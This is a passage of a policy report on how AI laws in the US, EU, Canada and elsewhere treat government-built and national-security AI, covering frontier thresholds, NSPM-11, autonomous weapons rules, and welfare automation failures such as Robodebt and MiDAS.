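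New York's other two exclusions exempt certain developers. The first covers accredited colleges and universities in New York State "to the extent" that they are doing academic research on AI models. It treats public and private universities alike, so Columbia gets the same exemption as the State University of New York. A university that sold access to its model as a commercial service would probably lose the exemption for that activity. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* points out that SB 53 has no academic exemption. Stanford, a private university with revenues in the billions, would therefore have to publish a full safety framework if it trained a frontier model, while Columbia could train one for research without publishing a framework.

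New York's act gives a broader exemption to Empire AI, a consortium of New York universities and research institutions that runs a shared computing centre at the University at Buffalo with state and private money. The consortium is exempt whether or not it is doing academic research, so it would stay exempt even if it trained a model above the threshold and offered that model to businesses. Nothing in the text appears to let a company avoid the act merely by renting the consortium's computers, since the company would still be the developer.

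An academic exemption makes sense for studies of how models work, which a regulator's paperwork would make slower and more expensive. It is harder to defend for models trained with 10^26 operations, because the danger of a model's weights leaking does not depend on why someone trained it. The gap is mostly theoretical for now because companies are building the strongest models. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend every year whether to change the definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer", which gives the state a regular chance to add public bodies.

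### Europe's wider definition

The EU AI Act covers governments as well as companies, because its definition of a provider expressly includes public authorities and agencies. Its duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, well before most of its rules for high-risk systems. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, the legal research institute LawAI calls the Act's distinction between models and systems somewhat artificial. Under that distinction, a model is a component, and a system is a particular arrangement in which someone can use it.

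Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to developers who build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses a "systemic risk". Providers of any model that poses such a risk must also test it, assess and reduce its risks across the EU, protect it from theft, and report serious incidents.

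The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training takes more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. If EUROPA's planned model used all its parameters on every token, it would pass that point after roughly 4 trillion tokens of training data, a modest amount today. The Act has no revenue test, so a university that earned nothing from its model would have the same main duties as OpenAI.

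The Act's wording does let public bodies avoid its duties in some cases. The duties begin when a provider places a model on the EU market, which the Act defines as supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays. The Commission's guidelines count uploading a model to a public repository as placing it on the market, so a university that publishes its model's weights should expect to comply. A ministry that trained a model purely for internal work might not have to. But the Act's preamble limits this exception to processes that are not essential to serving outsiders and do not affect people's rights, so a model that helps to decide benefit claims should not qualify. The Act also excludes models built solely for scientific research and systems used exclusively for the military or national security.

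Apertus illustrates the difference between the two approaches. The original version had 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which implies around 6 × 10^24 operations. That was too few for it to count as a frontier model in California or to be presumed a systemic risk in Europe. Its Swiss developers still had transparency duties under EU law, and they went well beyond these by publishing the training data and code.

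### Canada's two tracks

Canada's government chose separate rules for companies and departments. Its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, introduced in 2022, would have required businesses responsible for "high-impact" AI systems to assess and reduce risks of harm and biased output. These businesses would also have had to publish plain-language descriptions of their systems and tell the minister about material harm. The most serious offences would have carried fines of up to C$25 million or 5% of a company's global revenue, whichever was greater.

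The bill did not apply to federal government institutions. It also excluded products, services and activities under the direction or control of the defence minister or the heads of two intelligence agencies. A private company working for the military could therefore have been exempt for that work. In 2023 the government proposed a list of high-impact uses that included some by police and courts, but federal police would still have had no duties under the bill because it excluded federal institutions.

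The government had two main reasons for this exclusion. The bill was designed to regulate international and interprovincial trade in AI, and the Directive on Automated Decision-Making already governed federal departments. The trade argument explains why the bill left out provincial agencies, over which Parliament has limited power, but not why it left out federal departments, for which Parliament can legislate freely. Parliament did so in the Privacy Act, whose list of institutions the bill used to define the exclusion.

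Civil liberties groups and legal scholars objected that the directive was a poor substitute for a statute. The Treasury Board can rewrite it without a vote in Parliament, and it carries no fines comparable to those in the bill. It also covers administrative decisions and exempts national security systems, so it does not apply to some of the government's most intrusive uses of AI. But unlike the bill, the directive took effect, and departments were completing assessments under it years before the bill's duties for companies could have started. Since the bill lapsed, Canada has had stricter AI rules for government than for companies.

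### A voluntary review in Washington

The US government has no frontier statute, but it has started to review companies' models before release. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026, about two months after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had exceptional hacking abilities. The order directed agencies to develop classified tests of AI models' cyber capabilities and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Agencies must also design a voluntary scheme under which developers give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other "trusted partners". Those partners might include banks and power grid operators, which could use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their software.

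The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models, so formally it binds only federal agencies. Besides running the scheme, they must strengthen their own networks and help local governments, hospitals, banks and utilities get cybersecurity tools. They must also set up a clearinghouse with industry for finding and fixing software flaws, and the attorney general must prioritise prosecuting computer crime that involves AI. The order does not explain what would happen if a federal laboratory trained a covered model. A separate presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, covers AI for national security.

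The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the voluntary scheme could miss important models if major developers decline to take part or the government defines the covered models too narrowly. Thirty days might be too short to find the risks. Participation also has drawbacks for companies, including more probing questions about a model's design and training data. Gathering this sensitive information in federal systems could make them a more attractive target for hackers.

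The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, sets the threshold for a covered model and then decides which models meet it, in consultation with other officials. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that combining these jobs leaves nobody outside with the expertise and authority to catch mistakes. The NSA also has its own interest in hacking tools, which makes an outside check more valuable.

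The Federation proposes that the Pentagon appoint federally funded research centres as independent assessors. Its candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which already have secure facilities and experience with AI and cybersecurity. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI companies. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology would publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. This would make the tests more credible, but the assessors would be independent mainly of the companies, because much of their funding comes from the Pentagon, which includes the NSA.

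It is doubtful that companies can refuse a review in practice. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public access. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the administration approved a broad launch in early July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a progressive critic of the administration, concludes that the scheme is voluntary in name only. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, also calls the result involuntary licensing. The events partly support these conclusions. The export controls were a separate legal power, and the Center for American Progress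 accepts that using them on Mythos may have been legitimate, but a company that had just seen a competitor forced to withdraw its models would be reluctant to refuse a request.

The administration reportedly finalised the framework for these reviews in early August but did not publish it. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three unnamed people who said the framework would exempt models with openly available weights. If so, it would also exempt any university or laboratory that released its model as openly as Apertus. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed the models it covers among the things outsiders did not know. A public laboratory can't tell from the order whether the government would expect it to take part in the reviews.

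### Federal bills and the future of state laws

The Trump administration also wants to stop states from regulating AI developers. An executive order of December 2025 directs federal agencies to challenge state laws that burden AI too heavily, and DWT considers the California and New York acts prime targets. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, but Congress can pass a federal law that overrides state law, which is called *preemption*.

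In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to do this for AI development, which it called "an inherently interstate phenomenon". The proposal would leave states free to decide how they use AI themselves, for example in policing and schools, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. States could therefore lose their frontier laws for companies and keep laws like Connecticut's, which binds only state agencies. Unless Congress replaced the frontier laws, most of the states' remaining rules would be stricter for government than for companies.

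The Great American AI Act, a draft bill from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would preempt state laws on AI development, but not on its use, for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would also bring rules like those of California and New York into federal law. The draft came out in June, shortly after Illinois had also passed a frontier safety bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). LawAI called the draft the best federal attempt so far but opposed passing it as written. It wanted narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

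The two sponsors and four colleagues introduced part of that plan as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, according to the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The bill would place heavier duties on larger developers, including model cards and risk-management frameworks. Its definition of catastrophic risk resembles the states' but adds cyber weapons. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) says a "large" developer would need revenues above $50 million and at least $1 billion of qualifying spending, while a "very large" one would need revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending.

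The spending test would cover rich start-ups with few sales better than the state laws do. But a developer must also meet a revenue test to fall into the upper tiers, so a national laboratory could spend $10 billion on a model and stay out of them if its government funding did not count as revenue.

The bill was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). If it does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Democrats are due to control both chambers by then, according to Smith's *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026). New York's act will also have been in force for two days.

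## What rules govern AI that a state builds in its own laboratories and security agencies?

Since November 2025 the US Department of Energy has been linking its 17 national laboratories into one AI programme, the Genesis Mission. The executive order that launched it, *Launching the Genesis Mission*, presents AI as a race for global technology dominance. It puts the department in charge of a secure platform that will combine the laboratories' supercomputers with federal scientific data, AI models and automated experiments. The National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health also have important roles, according to FedScoop. US states' frontier AI laws don't clearly apply to federal laboratories, so most rules for these models must come from the federal government.

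### What the laboratories build

A "models team" with experts from all 17 laboratories develops the AI. According to the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission Models Team*, the team's products include frontier reasoning models tuned for the department and for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's nuclear weapons. The team also builds agents on top of the best reasoning models from US companies. These agents are meant to develop hypotheses, run simulations, carry out experiments and manage production, so some will operate real equipment.

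Other models are for particular sciences, including materials, chemistry, physics and biology. The team trains or adapts them on the laboratories' own simulations and experimental results. Some are "surrogates", which imitate slow simulations. A physicist studying how a hot plasma behaves can get an approximate answer in seconds instead of waiting hours for a supercomputer, then run the full simulation only on the most promising cases.

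Private companies are closely involved in all this. The Department of Energy lists dozens of partner organisations, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI.

### Could a laboratory train a frontier model?

The laboratories' computers are a better guide than their current models to whether they could pass the 10^26 operations that define a frontier model in California and New York. The number of operations in a training run is roughly

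chips × peak operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds,

where utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the run achieves.

In October 2025 the Energy Department announced two machines for Argonne National Laboratory: Equinox, with 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, and Solstice, with 100,000. Their advertised combined speed is 2,200 exaflops (2.2 × 10^21 operations per second), or 2 × 10^16 operations per second per chip. That figure assumes very imprecise 4-bit numbers and a shortcut that skips some zeros. With the 16-bit numbers common in training, and without the shortcut, each chip can do about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second. Chips also spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. Meta reported that its chips ran at 38% to 43% of their maximum speed when it trained its largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,000 of them, so 40% is a reasonable assumption.

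| | Equinox | Solstice |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Operations per second at 40% utilisation | 10^19 | 10^20 |
| Time to reach 10^25 (EU systemic-risk threshold) | 12 days | 28 hours |
| Time to reach 10^26 (California and New York) | 116 days | 12 days |
| Total in a 90-day run | 7.8 × 10^25 | 7.8 × 10^26 |

Either machine could therefore train a frontier model. Equinox would need nearly four months if the whole machine were devoted to the run, but scientific supercomputers usually serve many projects at once. With a third of the machine, the run would take almost a year. Solstice would pass the threshold in about 15 days even if utilisation fell to 30%, as it might with so many chips to coordinate.

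Another candidate is El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, which the NNSA uses for classified weapons simulations. Its roughly 44,000 AMD chips can each perform about 10^15 16-bit operations per second. At 40% utilisation it would need a little over two months, though an AI run of that length would displace the simulations the NNSA bought the machine for.

Tuning a company's model takes far less computing power than training one, so the models team could produce a very capable model while using far fewer than 10^26 operations itself. The threshold is also a poor measure of danger for specialised science models. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations for most models but only 10^23 for those trained mainly on biological sequences. Equinox would pass 10^23 operations in less than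 three hours.

### What a laboratory has to test and report

The Genesis order covers security in much more detail than what the models might do. It requires the platform to meet federal standards for classified information, supply chains and cybersecurity, and calls for strict vetting of outside users. The energy secretary must report to the president every year on matters such as the platform's capabilities, scientific results and partnerships. However, the order does not specifically require anyone to assess a model for dangerous capabilities or to report an AI incident.

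LawAI sees the order as a timely opportunity to modernise oversight of "dual-use" research, which can be used for both good and harm. In biology, for example, federal rules mainly cover experiments with dangerous pathogens and toxins, so they are poorly suited to an AI model that designs a new toxin but does not make or test it.

The Department of Energy's models team tests its work with open tools and benchmarks that it makes itself. These check each model's robustness, scientific validity and safety, and whether it still works on new kinds of problem. The team also keeps a searchable repository with a card describing each model, dataset and agent. This looks much like good practice at an AI company, except that the repository is secure and for the department's own work. The department doesn't say who outside the team checks the tests, or what score would stop a model from being used.

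General federal rules fill part of the gap. OMB's memorandum M-25-21 requires the department to assess any high-impact AI in its civilian systems. A model that suggests new battery materials would rarely qualify as high-impact, but an AI agent that handles hazardous chemicals could. Work with hazardous chemicals and biological agents is on the memorandum's list of presumed high-impact uses.

The department's internal directives apply to most laboratories through their contracts. A contractor such as UChicago Argonne must follow the directives listed in its contract, and the department can add to that list. Existing rules already require laboratories to report cybersecurity breaches and serious operational accidents. If a spy stole a model's weights, the laboratory would have to report the theft as a breach. If an AI agent mixed the wrong chemicals and injured a technician, the laboratory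 would report an injury, but the investigation might not reveal the model's part in it. Neither kind of rule clearly covers a tuned model that turns out during testing to be unexpectedly good at designing nerve agents, if nobody steals it or gets hurt. Neither the Genesis order nor the models team's description sets a deadline for reporting such a discovery to anyone.

The NNSA would be well placed to look for some of these dangers. It has been testing companies' models for nuclear risks since 2024, using classified knowledge that the companies lack. The department could issue a directive requiring the same tests for its own models without needing Congress.

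### The 2024 rules for national security AI

M-25-21 does not apply to AI that is part of a national security system. US law defines such a system as a government information system used for intelligence, codebreaking, military command, weapons or other work critical to military and intelligence missions, or one that handles classified information. Routine payroll and personnel software doesn't count as critical to such missions, even at the Pentagon. A single laboratory can have both national security systems and ordinary ones. If Livermore tuned a language model and put one copy on its open research network and another on a classified one, different rules would apply to each copy.

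From October 2024, President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) set the rules for the classified copy. AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* describes the memorandum as applying primarily to government. Its companion framework divided uses of AI into prohibited, high-impact and other uses.

Agencies could not use AI to track people solely because they had exercised a constitutional right such as free speech, to infer someone's religion or sexual orientation from biometric data alone, or to remove humans from decisions critical to a president's order to use nuclear weapons. Some bans were conditional. For instance, an agency could use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike, but only with rigorous testing and human oversight.

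High-impact uses were legal but needed more care. One was identifying people in real time from biometrics alone so that soldiers or police could act against them. Another was designing or testing chemical and biological materials that somebody could accidentally turn into weapons, which is close to work a national laboratory might do.

The framework set minimum practices for high-impact uses, much like those in the civilian rules. These included an impact assessment, realistic testing, human oversight and monitoring, though chief AI officers could waive some of them. The framework was public, but agencies did not necessarily publish the assessments they wrote under it.

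### What replaced them

President Trump cancelled this arrangement on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which covers the framework. The new memorandum neither lists high-impact uses nor requires impact assessments. It forbids national security agencies to use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct unlawful surveillance. Most of that was already illegal, but the memorandum also forbids developing AI for these purposes.

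Under NSPM-11, agencies should preferably adapt commercial or open-source AI. If security or the nature of the mission makes a commercial product unsuitable, they may customise a model themselves or develop one internally, and should share it with other national security agencies where possible. The memorandum also assigns the Energy Department to develop national security AI through the Genesis Mission, so the models team's work falls partly under these rules.

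All AI that the agencies adopt, including AI they build, must be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The memorandum defines all four terms. For example, people can monitor and correct the operation and results of a controllable system, and can shape the internal behaviour of a steerable one towards given objectives. Agencies must also test systems and protect them against theft, tampering and failure.

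These requirements are sensible for any powerful model, and in one respect they go further than California's, because companies there set their own standards. But they mostly concern whether a system does what its operators want, and a system for tracking protesters could be both reliable and controllable. The memorandum relies on separate law to forbid that use, and on commanders and agency heads to obey it. Its last section states that the memorandum creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court.

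NSPM-11 also contains no duty to report incidents. It defines "AI incident response" to include dealing with malfunctions and hostile attacks but never uses the term, perhaps because a drafter cut the provision that went with it. In October 2026 the NSA (2026) and other agencies published advice on preparing for and managing incidents involving what they call "super intelligence". This advice may help an organisation write a plan, but it doesn't oblige a security agency to tell anybody about a failure.

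### Were the new policies issued?

NSPM-11 left much of the detail to later documents. It gave the director of OMB and the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body that sets security rules for these systems, 90 days to issue a policy governing AI in them. The policy has to include reporting requirements and should be as consistent as possible with M-25-21, "to the extent appropriate". It could therefore restore much of what the framework required. The White House also ordered a classified annex within 90 days, and a risk-management strategy and standard testing methods within 120 days.

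The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) allows the committee to direct an agency to take any lawful action needed to protect a national security system from a known or reasonably suspected threat. The committee could presumably order an agency to disconnect a compromised model. Discrimination or a mistaken watchlist entry is not an information security threat, so the agency would need another rule to address either.

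The 90-day deadline passed on 3 September 2026, and in early December there was still no clear public sign of the governance policy. The policy may not be late, because the government could have issued it with restricted circulation, but the public can't currently read a replacement for the 2024 framework. Agencies probably still have the internal policies they wrote under that framework, since NSPM-11 directs them to revise their policies after the new guidance appears. It is hard to tell from outside how much of the old protection survives in those policies.

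NSPM-11 set the same deadline for updating the Pentagon's main directive on autonomous weapons. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, covers the development and use of autonomous functions in weapons. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. With some exceptions, senior officials must review an autonomous weapon before formal development begins and again before the military fields it. The deputy defence secretary can waive these reviews in cases of urgent military need. AI law rarely requires a review before development, and usually applies only when somebody is about to use the system.

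No new version of that directive had clearly appeared by December either. The old one should remain in force until it is replaced, because an order to update a directive does not cancel it. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on 2 December that the Pentagon wanted its new command for drones and robotics to reach initial operating capability by October 2027. The plan has target dates for choosing a commander and consulting Congress, but Vincent does not mention a revised directive.

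Earlier defence acts require the Pentagon to notify Congress of changes to Directive 3000.09 and to report every year on autonomous weapons it has approved or deployed. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061* records a newer provision on waivers and legal reviews. The public learns less, and the Pentagon has been "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive to particular weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

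The scope of a revised directive is also disputed. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. If the Pentagon accepted this, an AI model that only recommends targets to a drone's operator might need the kind of review that now applies to the drone.

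### The case for speed, and the replies

The administration argues first that rivals are building military AI with little concern for human oversight or civil liberties, and that American soldiers will be worse protected if their government takes years to approve each tool. Slow adoption may also hurt civilians, if better AI would make strikes more precise. The White House accuses previous administrations of creating "undue bureaucracy" and of letting agencies depend on single suppliers.

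Its other argument is about who should be responsible. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) promises AI that preserves clear lines of accountability. In this view, a military decision is legitimate because voters choose a president, who directs civilian and military leaders, who in turn direct the people carrying out the mission. An unelected company that can switch off or alter a model during an operation breaks that chain. The memorandum therefore requires contracts to prevent suppliers from disabling or materially changing a system without the government's knowledge and approval.

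Building AI in-house is the surest way for a state to keep suppliers out of the chain of command, but it also removes a check on how the government uses AI. A supplier can ask what the government wants a model for and sometimes refuse to provide it, while laboratory staff who object can complain internally or resign. The chain of command makes subordinates answerable to their superiors, but that is of limited help to people outside it who are harmed by the AI, particularly if the system is secret.

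EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that NSPM-11 directs agencies to respect rights without specifying how. The 2024 framework gave them concrete steps. EPIC also criticises the references to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", because the Constitution and many privacy protections also cover noncitizens in the United States. The memorandum separately requires compliance with the Constitution, so the wording takes no rights away, but an official who relied on the narrower phrase could overlook people with valid claims. EPIC's main criticism would be somewhat weaker if the new governance policy turned out to be detailed and public.

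Fielding systems quickly also carries military risks. Gallego (2026), a US senator, warned in a letter that hastily fielded systems could cause friendly-fire incidents. He wrote that an accident abroad might lead a host country to restrict American bases or flights, which would give adversaries a reason to manipulate the systems to cause one. He questioned whether the Pentagon could study such risks properly in the 90 days it had to rewrite its directive.

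*What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), contains more favourable assessments by two former officials, Nguyen and Horowitz. Vinh Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, thinks the government is adapting to a technology it cannot build for itself. The Biden administration sent frontier models to a civilian standards body for voluntary testing, whereas NSPM-11 brings testing into the security agencies and makes it a condition of contracts. Nguyen considers the new standard precise, provided that the agencies develop independent evaluation and acquire the staff and computers to do it.

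He doesn't think the executive should decide alone what counts as unlawful surveillance. He wants Congress to put the main elements of NSPM-11 into law, along with the revised weapons rules and money for independent testing. A statute would be harder to undo, because repealing it takes a vote of Congress, while a president can rescind a predecessor's memorandum alone, as happened to NSM-25. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) shows some support for legislation, though a committee vote is an early step.

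Michael Horowitz, who worked on autonomous weapons policy at the Pentagon under Biden, sees more continuity than change. Experts in both parties have long wanted identifiable humans to be responsible for military AI, and the Pentagon was expected to update its weapons directive anyway. But he has doubts about implementation, because an accountability system works only if the people running it respect checks and balances, and he thinks many in Congress don't trust this White House to do so.

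DiMolfetta (2026), in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, reports that the White House has since given its AI portfolio to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. He will lead a task force on AI's risks and opportunities, with 120 days to report. He will have access to secret evidence about foreign AI that a civilian regulator would lack. But his agencies also use AI and are supposed to help write its rules, so his appointment does not provide the outside check that Nguyen and Horowitz want from Congress.

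### Europe's national security exclusions

European governments also build military AI. France's defence ministry, for example, has its own AI agency, AMIAD, with a classified supercomputer. The EU AI Act exempts AI systems that are placed on the market, put into service or used *exclusively* for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a private contractor builds them. Unlike the American rules for national security systems, the Act sets no substitute standard, because the EU's treaties leave national security to each member state. France can therefore decide how strictly to regulate AMIAD.

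The Council of Europe's AI convention excludes national defence entirely, in line with the organisation's founding statute. A country need not apply the convention to other national security work, such as spying or counter-terrorism, but that work must still respect international human rights law and the country's own democratic institutions.

That condition has some force in Europe, where people can take their governments to the European Court of Human Rights. In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), the court found that Britain's bulk interception of communications violated the right to privacy, partly because no independent body had authorised it. The judgment didn't depend on any AI law, and similar reasoning could apply to a model that an intelligence agency trained on intercepted messages. The court has no power over the United States, Canada or Japan, which have also signed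 the AI convention.

### Models with civilian and military users

The word "exclusively" matters most for general-purpose models, because the same model can summarise both hospital records and army intelligence reports. According to the AI Act's preamble, a provider that sells a system for both military and civilian purposes must comply with the Act. If a civilian system is used for military purposes, that use is outside the Act, but the provider's duties on the civilian side remain.

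If a defence ministry builds an AI system for the army and later lends it to the police, even temporarily, the Act covers the police use. Whoever uses the system for the new purpose must make sure that it complies. The Act therefore treats law enforcement as separate from national security, although a terrorism investigation can involve both.

The convention reaches broadly similar results, with more discretion for governments:

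| Who builds and uses the AI | EU AI Act | Council of Europe convention |
|---|---|---|
| A defence ministry builds a system and uses it only for military planning | Excluded | Excluded |
| An intelligence agency builds a system and uses it only for spying | Excluded | Country may leave it out, subject to human rights law |
| Police borrow the ministry's system to look for burglars | Covered | Covered |
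| A company sells a system to banks and to the army | Covered, except for the army's use | Banks' use covered by whatever measures the country has chosen for companies; army's use excluded |

The AI Act imposes separate duties on developers of general-purpose models, and its military exclusion mentions AI systems but not models, while its research exclusion mentions both. A developer that sells a model to banks and the army must provide the usual documentation and, if the model is powerful enough, meet the systemic-risk duties. A developer that sells only to armies has a good argument that the military exclusion should protect it, but it would have to rely more on the Act's purpose than its wording. A ministry that trains a model for its own soldiers can more easily argue that it is exempt, because it never places the model on the market.

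A government might call a model a national security project to avoid the Act, but the EU's Court of Justice has resisted a similar move. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), it held that EU privacy law still applied when France required telecoms companies to keep customers' data for national security, because the companies processed the data. The court distinguished this from a state's own agencies collecting data without involving companies. If the court took the same approach to AI, a company would struggle to escape its duties by pointing to a military customer, while an agency that built and ran the same model itself might have none.

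## Does the state's power over people justify stricter duties?

Governments can do things to people that most companies cannot, and the usual case for stricter public-sector duties starts from that difference. It runs roughly like this:

1. The state can tax people, detain them and withhold income they live on, all without their agreement.
2. Someone who thinks an agency treats them badly can't take their custom to another one.
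3. Software repeats the same mistake in every case it handles, so an error can spread through a whole population before anyone notices.
4. Whoever can impose serious harm that people cannot avoid should have good evidence before acting.
5. A public body should therefore have to prove more about a system before using it on people than a company whose customers can leave.

The fourth step is a moral claim, but courts already apply a similar principle. A prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, while a company suing over an unpaid bill only has to show that its claim is more likely than not to be true, largely because a conviction can put someone in prison. Errors spread just as fast through a company's software as through a government's, so the case for treating governments differently rests on their power to coerce people and on people's lack of an alternative. This argument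 covers mistakes and unfair treatment, but a ruler using AI to seize power would be a different problem.

### Due process for software

The best-known legal version of this argument is *Technological Due Process* (2008), by the law professor Danielle Citron. American agencies traditionally consulted the public before making a general rule, and gave a person notice and a hearing before applying it to them. Citron argued that an automated system makes and applies rules at the same time, without either set of safeguards. Programmers inevitably change a rule when they turn it into code, and the public, politicians and courts cannot review the change. A claimant who contests the result may have had no meaningful notice, and the hearing officer tends to assume that the computer is right.

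One of her examples was Colorado's benefits system, which still has similar problems. Colorado Center on Law and Policy's *Reform the CBMS* (2025) cites a 2023 audit of people who lost benefits for failing to provide information. More than 85% of them had never been told what information the state needed.

Citron also thought that the test American courts use to decide how much procedure a person deserves, from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), fails for decisions made with software. A court weighs what the person could lose, and how far an extra safeguard would reduce mistakes, against the cost to the government. Suppose that examining a benefits system costs $300,000 and has a 10% chance of finding an error that costs each claimant $2,000. The expected benefit for one claimant is 0.1 × $2,000, or $200, so no court would order the examination. The expected benefit for 10,000 claimants with the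 same problem is $2 million, but a court that hears one case at a time mainly considers the $200.

She proposed supplementing individual hearings with "inquisitorial" quality control, in which somebody investigates the system as a whole. An impact assessment before launch is one way to do this. *The Automated Administrative State* (2020) adds that agencies often automated to contain costs, and that wrong rules usually got into the code through mistakes or inattention. An agency trying to save money is unlikely to pay for a voluntary check, which makes a compulsory one more useful.

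### The argument in a global index

Adams, Adeleke and colleagues (2026) apply the same reasoning worldwide in *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026*, calling for governments to hold public-sector AI to a higher standard "because it exercises public power".

Their index covers 135 countries between November 2023 and September 2025. Researchers for each country answered questionnaires with up to 382 questions, and a separate team reviewed the answers. A country's score, before any penalty, is the average across five areas of

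0.6 × government policy + 0.1 × civil society + 0.3 × wider conditions.

The policy score reflects both the policies a government has adopted and evidence that it has acted. Data on wider conditions, such as the rule of law, come from existing datasets. A government then loses points if there is credible evidence that it has used AI in ways that pose an unacceptable risk to human rights, the rule of law or democracy.

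Governments' own use of AI was the weakest of the five areas. Countries had policies on its topics in 31% of cases, compared with 42% across all areas. Only 26% of countries had a policy on fair and accountable purchasing of AI, and only 18% required public disclosure of government algorithms, the lowest figure in the index, while 58% had some policy on AI transparency in general. Adams and colleagues conclude that governments increasingly regulate AI in the market without accounting for their own use of it. The contrast is slightly smaller than it looks, because a general transparency policy may also cover government agencies.

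The researchers found evidence of unacceptable-risk uses in 35 countries, and more than half of the cases involved mass biometric surveillance. The 35 include Canada and the Netherlands, which Adams and colleagues also praise for disclosing government algorithms. The researchers acknowledge that misuse is easier to find in open countries, so the list is a poor guide to which governments behave worst. The index is good evidence that strict public-sector duties are rare, but it doesn't assess particular systems or how companies behave, so it can't show whether public AI does more harm than private AI.

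### Three welfare scandals

Australia's Robodebt scheme searched for benefit overpayments. A person's entitlement depended on their income in each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered a full year. The scheme divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight.

Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights, when she earns nothing. Averaging her income over the year makes it look as if she earned A$1,000 every fortnight. Under a simplified rule that cuts her benefit by 50 cents for each dollar she earns above A$200 a fortnight, the computer calculates an overpayment of 0.5 × (1,000 − 200), or A$400, for each of the 13 fortnights. She appears to owe A$5,200, although she has claimed correctly. The department left people like her to find old payslips and disprove the debt.

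A royal commission reported in 2023 that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging might be unlawful. The proposal that went to Cabinet omitted this warning. Legal review, a standard part of an impact assessment, had therefore caught the error, but nobody outside the government saw the advice. The scheme continued until November 2019, when the government conceded a court case. It might have ended several years earlier if the advice had been published or an outside reviewer had been involved.

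Michigan's system, MiDAS, went further and accused people of fraud. Crawford and Schultz (2019), in *AI Systems as State Actors*, describe how it compared unemployment claims with data from employers and other agencies. When it found a discrepancy, it sent claimants a questionnaire and gave them ten days to reply. One question asked why they had believed they were entitled to benefits, and the possible answers included "I needed the money". Many questionnaires never arrived, and others went to dormant accounts. Failing to return one or choosing certain answers led to a fraud finding, according to a summary of the Sixth Circuit's decision in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). The agency then demanded the money back with interest and quadruple penalties, and could take it from wages and tax refunds.

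MiDAS made more than 22,000 fraud findings, and 93% were wrong. Checking just five findings at random would almost certainly have exposed the problem, because the chance of all five being correct was 0.07^5, or less than one in 500,000. The state later acknowledged that no human had double-checked the computer's conclusions, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants*.

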